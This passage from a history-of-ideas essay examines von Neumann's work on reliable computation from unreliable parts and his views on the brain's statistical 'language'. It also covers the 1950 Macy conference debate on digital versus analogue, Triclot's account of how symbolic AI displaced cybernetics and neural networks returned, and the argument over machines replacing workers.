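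Von Neumann's alternative was to replace each line with a bundle of lines that carry the same message. A bundle signals "yes" when at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" when at most 7% are, and anything in between is a malfunction. Extra units compare randomly chosen lines to bring each bundle back towards having all its lines active or none. With units that fail once in 200 operations, a computer with 2,500 tubes needs bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. For a brain that makes one serious error in 10,000 years, he estimated bundles of 28,000 lines.

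Bundles of this size were impractical for engineers, but von Neumann thought they might be possible with components as small as neurons. McCulloch reported in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings. To make the system reliable enough, von Neumann had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

Von Neumann also considered an analogue use of the bundles, in which the proportion of active lines represents a number between 0 and 1. With 20,000 lines, each operation adds an error of about 1%, so a long calculation soon produces nonsense. He pointed out that these errors might not matter in the nervous system, where a signal may cross only about ten synapses between a sense organ and a muscle. He also warned that it is dangerous to identify the real world with the models built to explain it.

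### The language of the brain

Yale University invited von Neumann to give the Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to deliver them. MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* records that the unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death.

Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, again described the nervous system as partly digital and partly analogue, and now included heredity in the comparison. He argued that genes belong to the digital part but act by stimulating the production of enzymes, which belong to the analogue part.

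His main new argument concerned precision. He estimated that a nerve's firing rate can express a quantity to two or three decimal digits, whereas computers of the time worked with about ten or twelve. Computers need the extra digits because small errors accumulate. If each operation introduces a random error of one part in 1,000, the total error after 10,000 operations is typically about 10%, and later steps can magnify it further.

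In 1948 von Neumann had suspected that the brain's complicated tasks also required high internal precision, and that the digital method used in computers was the best clue to how the brain achieved it. In the book he accepted that the brain works with low precision. It gives up arithmetical precision for reliability, since losing a few impulses barely changes a firing rate. A system with such low precision cannot rely on long chains of calculation, so the brain must reach its results in fewer successive steps than a computer.

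Von Neumann called the brain's notation statistical, because the meaning of a message depends on how often impulses occur, not on the exact position of each one. Relations between the impulses in different nerves might also carry information. He concluded from the brain's low precision and short chains of operations that its language is not the language of mathematics. He compared logic and mathematics to Greek and Sanskrit, which exist because of history, not logical necessity. He suggested that people doing mathematics may be using a secondary language built on the one the nervous system uses.

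An earlier passage of the book, on computer codes, helps explain this idea. A programmer can give a computer instructions that make it interpret a second, more convenient code and so behave as if it were a different machine. Someone who saw only the convenient code would learn little about how the machine works. Von Neumann argued that the brain's primary language must differ considerably from conscious mathematics, but he did not say what that language is.

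The inventor Ray Kurzweil reads the book differently, writing in his foreword to the third edition that von Neumann defines "the essential equivalence of the human brain and a computer", despite deep differences in structure. Kurzweil relies on Turing's result that one machine can imitate another. That result concerns what a computer could calculate given a description of the brain's methods, while von Neumann's conclusion about language concerns the methods themselves. The two claims are compatible, but Kurzweil's summary gives little idea of how far von Neumann had moved from the comparison of 1945.

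### Two research programmes

Triclot argues that this "physics of information" produced two research programmes. The first aimed to get stable behaviour from unstable elements by finding new models of basic components. The second studied living things at the level of the cell and led towards artificial life. Istrail and Marcus instead treat the 1948 and 1952 texts as the outline of a single unfinished programme.

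Triclot's phrase fits von Neumann's ambitions. In the introduction to the 1952 lectures, von Neumann insisted that error is an essential part of how an automaton works, not an outside accident. He believed error needed a thermodynamic theory, like the one Szilard and Shannon had given for information. But he called his treatment "unsatisfactory" and said it fell far short of this goal. His calculations use ordinary probability and do not involve heat or energy.

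Triclot cites these lectures for the programme on components. They support him on the aim of getting stable behaviour from unstable elements, but von Neumann does not propose a new physical component. He arranges imperfect units so that their errors cancel out, and he represents everything that can go wrong inside a unit by a single number, ε. He also remarks that his "neuron" could equally well be an electrical relay. Later researchers continued this work as a theory of computation. Gács (1986), for example, starts from von Neumann's circuits and argues that a computer made of unreliable parts must actively maintain its stored information and do many things at once.

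Triclot has stronger evidence for the programme on cells, for which he cites the 1946 letter. Von Neumann did want to study the physical structure of very simple organisms, but by 1948 he was leaving the chemistry of living parts to others and defining his own parts by what they do. His self-copying machine also depends on a description that its copying component, B, can duplicate without interpreting it, as a machine copies punched tape. In Triclot's terms, this description is information-code rather than information-signal.

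Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, also sees a movement in this direction. He argues that von Neumann found serious limits in the mechanical model of the brain and looked for an alternative, which damaged the theoretical core of cybernetics. His heading for the last stage of this work is "From embodiment to abstraction".

Von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* fits that description. The first of the five main questions in its second part is about the role of logic. The "cells" of his model are squares in an imaginary grid, and each changes its state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. Researchers in artificial life later took up this model, as one would expect from Triclot's account, but the model contains none of the biology that von Neumann had proposed to Wiener in 1946.

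## The 1950 debate on digital and analogue, and the rise of artificial intelligence

While von Neumann was working on his automata, he also debated brains and computers with McCulloch and Pitts, whose neuron model he had borrowed. On 23 March 1950 the seventh Macy conference opened in New York with a talk by Ralph Gerard, the physiologist who had questioned von Neumann in Pasadena. McCulloch, Pitts and Wiener took part in the discussion that followed. Triclot considers this discussion a key document for the cybernetic conception of information.

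Gerard argued that the nervous system is more analogue than digital, which put the formal neuron in doubt. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences, he had already said this at the first meeting in 1946. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson then asked the group to tidy up its vocabulary. They were contrasting "analogical" with "digital" and "continuous" with "discontinuous", and also using the word "coding", which he found obscure. He asked whether a model plane in a wind tunnel counted as an analogical device for making calculations about a real plane. Von Neumann replied that precise definitions were very difficult and that scientists did not use the words uniformly.

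In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, Piccinini finds at least three meanings of "digital" and "analogue" in the discussion. Some speakers were describing variables, which are either separate or continuous. Others meant kinds of machine: the digital computer, which manipulates strings of separate states, and the differential analyser, which solves equations mainly by integrating continuous signals. The words could also refer to codes, since a device can represent a quantity by digits or by something that varies with it. A nerve can be digital in one sense and analogue in another, because its impulses are all-or-none but it often conveys a quantity by how frequently it fires.

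### Von Neumann, Wiener and Pitts

Triclot finds three positions in the debate and considers von Neumann's the most radical. Von Neumann said that switching organs, natural or man-made, are in reality continuous, and that their discrete actions are "simulated on the background of continuous processes". People call an organ digital when limited variations in its input hardly affect the main features of its behaviour. He added that in almost all of physics the underlying reality is analogue, and the digital procedure is usually a human device for describing it.

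Wiener explained digital behaviour by "fields of attraction". For example, if a circuit settles at either 0 or 5 volts, a disturbance that moves it from 0 to 1 volt will be followed by a return to 0, and one that moves it from 5 to 4 volts by a return to 5. The outcome is uncertain only in a band in the middle, which is as small as possible in a digital device. Wiener took a pragmatic general view. He said that people use the continuous or the discrete description, whichever is easier in the situation, and that both are abstractions that do not fit it completely.

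Julian Bigelow said that the comparison with computers is useful only if it leads to new insight, and that it might soon be more useful to study where the nervous system differs from the model. Pitts replied that digital and analogue are not opposites. The two kinds of device were defined independently, so a third kind was possible, and a computing machine could be continuous without being analogue in the engineer's sense. Piccinini now defends a similar view. Firing rates vary by degrees but consist of separate impulses, so he concludes that the nervous system computes in a way of its own.

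Triclot concludes that the cyberneticians gave priority to the analogue side of information, and that for them symbols are ultimately always signals. This describes von Neumann well but Wiener less well, since Wiener called the continuous description an abstraction too, which leaves neither description more basic.

The claim that matter is continuous also does not imply that information is inseparable from its matter, which is what Triclot means by information-signal. Wiener's circuit pulls a range of voltages towards the same two values, so a user can ignore the exact voltage, and another device with two stable states could carry the same message. Here the continuous physics explains how information-code is possible. The remarks Triclot quotes from von Neumann, Wiener and Pitts are about organs, machines and descriptions, and none of them uses the word "information", so the theory of information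 he finds in them is partly his own construction.

Triclot corrects a common picture of von Neumann. The American Society for Cybernetics places mathematicians like him on the digital side of the dispute, but it also reports a message he sent to the 1949 conference, which he did not attend. He claimed that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, so other mechanisms, such as the biochemistry of individual neurons, must contribute. This pleased the physiologists, but McCulloch defended the formal neuron, and Pitts ended the argument by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid.

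The objections of 1950 had little effect on how people later used the words "digital" and "analogue". In *The Disunity of Cybernetics and the Digital*, Kline (2017) asks why they became a fixed pair so quickly in the United States, although participants had warned that the terms were vague and not logical opposites.

### Machines that act

Triclot argues that the cyberneticians modelled their machines on a living thing that acts rather than on a mind that manipulates symbols. Such a machine finds its way in a changing environment and adapts its behaviour to a goal. He credits this point to the historian of science Andrew Pickering, who made it in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010).

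Some of the best evidence for Triclot's view comes from Wiener, who compared the automated factory to a complete animal with sense organs and effectors (the parts that act), and the ordinary computer to an isolated brain. McCulloch also supports Triclot, recalling in his *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown how feedback applies to regulation and goal-directed activity, "from steam engines to human societies".

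Pickering's book gives weaker support, because Triclot himself cites it as a study of cybernetics in the United Kingdom, and a conclusion about British machines may not apply to the circle around Wiener, McCulloch and von Neumann. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby attended only one Macy conference, in 1952, where he presented his homeostat, a machine that restored its own stability after a disturbance. Bigelow and Pitts pressed him to explain in what sense it learned.

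The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the Macy discussions by topic, counting each presentation and its debate as one unit. The American Society for Cybernetics reproduces his figures. Seventeen units dealt with a logical machine as a model of both brain and computer, seven with analogies between organisms and machines, and at most five with robots. Dupuy chose the categories himself, and a count of topics does not show what people concluded. Gerard's talk, for instance, was about the logical model but attacked it. Even so, the logic of the brain took up more of the programme than Triclot's summary suggests.

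### The objection from logic

McCulloch and Pitts called their 1943 paper a logical calculus, and in it they treated the firing of a neuron as a proposition. This is hard to see as a rejection of symbols. Dupuy traces later computational theories of mind back to the paper in a 1994 book on the origins of cognitive science. Havelange (1995) reviews the book at length in *Article critique : Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*.

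In Dupuy's account, the logicians of the 1930s, above all Turing, first made it possible to regard the mind as a logical machine. McCulloch and Pitts then described the brain as a machine of the same kind, and the computer came only afterwards. McCulloch's approach led to the functionalism of the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so the same state could exist in neurons or in electronic circuits. Triclot's information-code likewise does not depend on a particular material.

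The objection is stronger because McCulloch himself, in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, called the nervous system "par excellence a logical machine". A similar objection applies to Wiener's side of the movement. In *Modelizando a cognição*, Vilalta quotes Dupuy on the other founding paper of 1943, in which Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow looked for the same feedback arrangement in animals and machines, even though animals consist of proteins and machines of electronic tubes. They too set the material aside, so a model of action can be as abstract as a model of reasoning.

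Triclot could find a reply in Dupuy's own work. As Havelange reports, Dupuy also calls cybernetics intrinsically physicalist, because it tried to extend physics to the mind. McCulloch wanted to show how a physical brain could embody thought, and claimed that the brain was a machine in structure as well as function. Fodor and Pylyshyn came much later and built on the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dupuy also regards modern connectionism as McCulloch's direct heir, so the formal neuron did not lead only to symbolic theories. McCulloch himself combined logic with physics. In one essay he both called the nervous system a logical machine and described sensation as "entropic coupling between us and the physical world".

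The reply works only in part, because Dupuy and Triclot use "physicalist" differently. Dupuy means that mind belongs to the physical world and that science can explain it as such. Triclot also means that information cannot be separated from its particular matter. McCulloch accepted the first idea, but his logical neurons are evidence against the second. Triclot's reading is therefore more convincing for von Neumann's remarks in 1950 and Wiener's projects than for McCulloch's theory of the brain.

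### How symbolic AI took over

Triclot holds that the artificial intelligence programme launched at Dartmouth in 1956 replaced cybernetics in computer science. He points to the cybernetics movement's weak institutions and personal quarrels, and also to the military funding of American research. In January 1947, Wiener publicly refused to share his work when he replied to an engineer at Boeing, which was involved in guided missile programmes.

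In his 2006 paper, Triclot also argues that the movement brought together an unusual mixture of subjects because working with biologists and social scientists let Wiener escape what he saw as the militarisation of science. Wiener disliked the new way of organising research, which he called "Megabuck Science", as much as its purposes. Administrators split projects among scientists and kept the scientists apart for secrecy. Triclot sees cybernetics as Wiener's attempt at a more democratic alternative.

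The later Macy conferences give this account some support. McCulloch opened the ninth, in 1952, by complaining that secrecy around the projects of von Neumann and the psychologist Alex Bavelas kept relevant work out of the discussion. Wiener and von Neumann, two of the group's leading figures, had stopped attending after March 1950, so symbolic AI did not face a united movement in 1956.

Wiener's refusal of military money took him out of computer science, but it doesn't explain why researchers who accepted that money preferred symbols to neurons. Von Neumann, for example, did secret work and kept writing about the nervous system until his last illness. Triclot says only that politics is part of the explanation, which is as much as the evidence supports.

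Malapi-Nelson argues that cybernetics collapsed because of tensions in its own theory of machines, and rejects the usual explanations that blame outside causes such as lack of funding. He also says cyberneticians believed that machines can be immaterial, which is close to the opposite of Triclot's reading. If he is right, symbolic AI developed an idea already present in cybernetics.

Some founders of AI saw its relationship to cybernetics in a similar way. According to Vilalta, Marvin Minsky named artificial intelligence as one of three directions open to cybernetics, along with self-organising systems and the simulation of human thought. Newell described a split within cybernetics between researchers who worked on symbolic systems and those who worked on continuous ones. This split resembles Triclot's distinction between code and signal, but Newell places both sides within cybernetics. Both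 accounts suggest that AI arose from a division within cybernetics rather than displacing it from outside.

The change also continued after 1956. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, compared the impact of publications from the two traditions and found that the symbolic approach was dominant from the early 1960s. Dartmouth gave symbolic AI a name and a programme, but research on neural networks continued. Frank Rosenblatt worked on the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that could learn, from 1957 to 1961, and Dupuy counts this as properly cybernetic research.

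### Neural networks and the "revenge of symbols"

Cardon and colleagues describe how neural networks returned. In classical AI, people wrote the rules and the computer applied them to data to obtain results. In machine learning, people supply data together with the results they want, and the computer derives the rules by adjusting a model until the model produces those results.

Cardon and colleagues illustrate the change with a 2012 image-recognition contest. Competitors had to classify pictures from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. A researcher they interviewed recalled that Geoffrey Hinton's team beat the best conventional systems by about ten percentage points. Asked whether the winning models differed fundamentally from his work of the 1980s, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said they were exactly the same. The researcher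 said the method would never have worked without the team's linked graphics processors and exceptional programming skill. Cardon and colleagues themselves credit the growth of computing power and access to enormous databases.

Triclot questions the apparent victory of cybernetics. Today's machine learning depends on powerful processors and huge quantities of data, neither of which the cyberneticians had. It works only after people and instruments have turned the world into data, which he regards as symbolic information. He therefore suggests that neural networks may conceal a "revenge of symbols", reversing the title of Cardon and colleagues' article.

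Whether he is right depends on what counts as a symbol. A computer processes a photograph as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point, and in the 2012 contest it also needed a label chosen by a person. Any suitable computer can store the same numbers, so in Triclot's terms they are information-code. But a brightness value of 140 is not a symbol in the sense of symbolic AI, where symbols stand for things such as "triangle" and rules connect them. The revenge is therefore one for digital coding, and it does little to vindicate the Dartmouth programme. Triclot himself says that the change goes beyond a choice between machine learning and symbolic AI.

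He also contrasts machines that process data with the machines the cyberneticians wanted, which would act on the world. His own examples blur this contrast. Early in the chapter he cites autonomous vehicles and Amazon's robotic warehouses as cybernetic machines that have finally arrived. A self-driving car both processes data and acts, since it uses a trained network to recognise its surroundings and then steers accordingly.

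### LeCun's recogniser and von Neumann's triangle

Triclot's main example of continuity is the character recogniser that LeCun's team demonstrated in 1993. In his view, it addressed the same problem of recognising incomplete forms that von Neumann had raised in 1948.

The comparison is good in an important respect. Von Neumann had suggested that a network might describe the ability to recognise a triangle more simply than any list of cases. LeCun's team trained their network on labelled examples, and the strengths of its connections took the place of a definition of every possible handwritten 7.

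It differs from von Neumann's proposal in three ways:

- It read a small set of characters, whereas von Neumann was asking about the general ability to see that two things look alike.
- Von Neumann wanted to describe connections that already exist in a brain. LeCun's team had a procedure for finding suitable connections, a subject that von Neumann's argument leaves out and that the Macy group seldom discussed.
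- A digital computer stored the network's connections as numbers. Anyone could have printed them out, so the network did have a complete formal description, although no reader could have recognised a 7 in it.

The cyberneticians had also tried to solve the problem. At the last Macy conference, in 1953, McCulloch reported on his and Pitts's theory of how nerve circuits recognise shapes and musical chords. He cited strong arguments against it and conceded with good humour that science advances through refutation. LeCun worked on the same problem and also used networks, but his success depended on having them learn from examples.

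The 1993 demonstration also complicates Triclot's account of why neural networks returned. LeCun's team had a network that could read characters long before the graphics processors and enormous data sets that Triclot calls essential. Those conditions better explain how neural networks came to dominate many fields after 2010 than why the method worked at all.

### Is replacement by robots a myth?

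Triclot draws a political conclusion from the comparison of brain and computer, and attributes it to Wiener. People reason better in undefined situations and machines are better at logical calculation, so the best arrangement is to couple the two, as the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider later proposed under the name "man-computer symbiosis". A machine can replace a worker only where an employer has already made the work mechanical. Triclot concludes that pure replacement is a myth, and that the danger comes from the people who profit from making human work mechanical.

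Wiener still expected automated factories to destroy many jobs, and he discussed the problem with Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union. The two positions are consistent if "replacement" refers to human abilities as a whole, since a machine can take over someone's job without matching everything that person can do.

Triclot admits that Wiener's position is perhaps most vulnerable here. Machines now learn, show what Triclot calls a form of intuition and pursue goals in new ways, and the cyberneticians did not foresee the combination of machine learning and big data. In reply, he points to the people who train and monitor AI systems, often in poor conditions, and argues that the idea of an autonomous robot hides their work.

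The admission is stronger than the reply. Software agents now carry out long programming tasks without a person directing each step, even when the instructions leave much undecided. This weakens the division of abilities the argument relies on. AI does depend on human labour, but it can still replace workers other than those it depends on.

The comparison of brain and computer does not establish a lasting limit on what machines can do either. Even if the brain works by different methods, as von Neumann concluded, a computer could still do the same job. Wiener's objection to employers who reduce people to parts of a machine would remain even if machines could do everything those people do.
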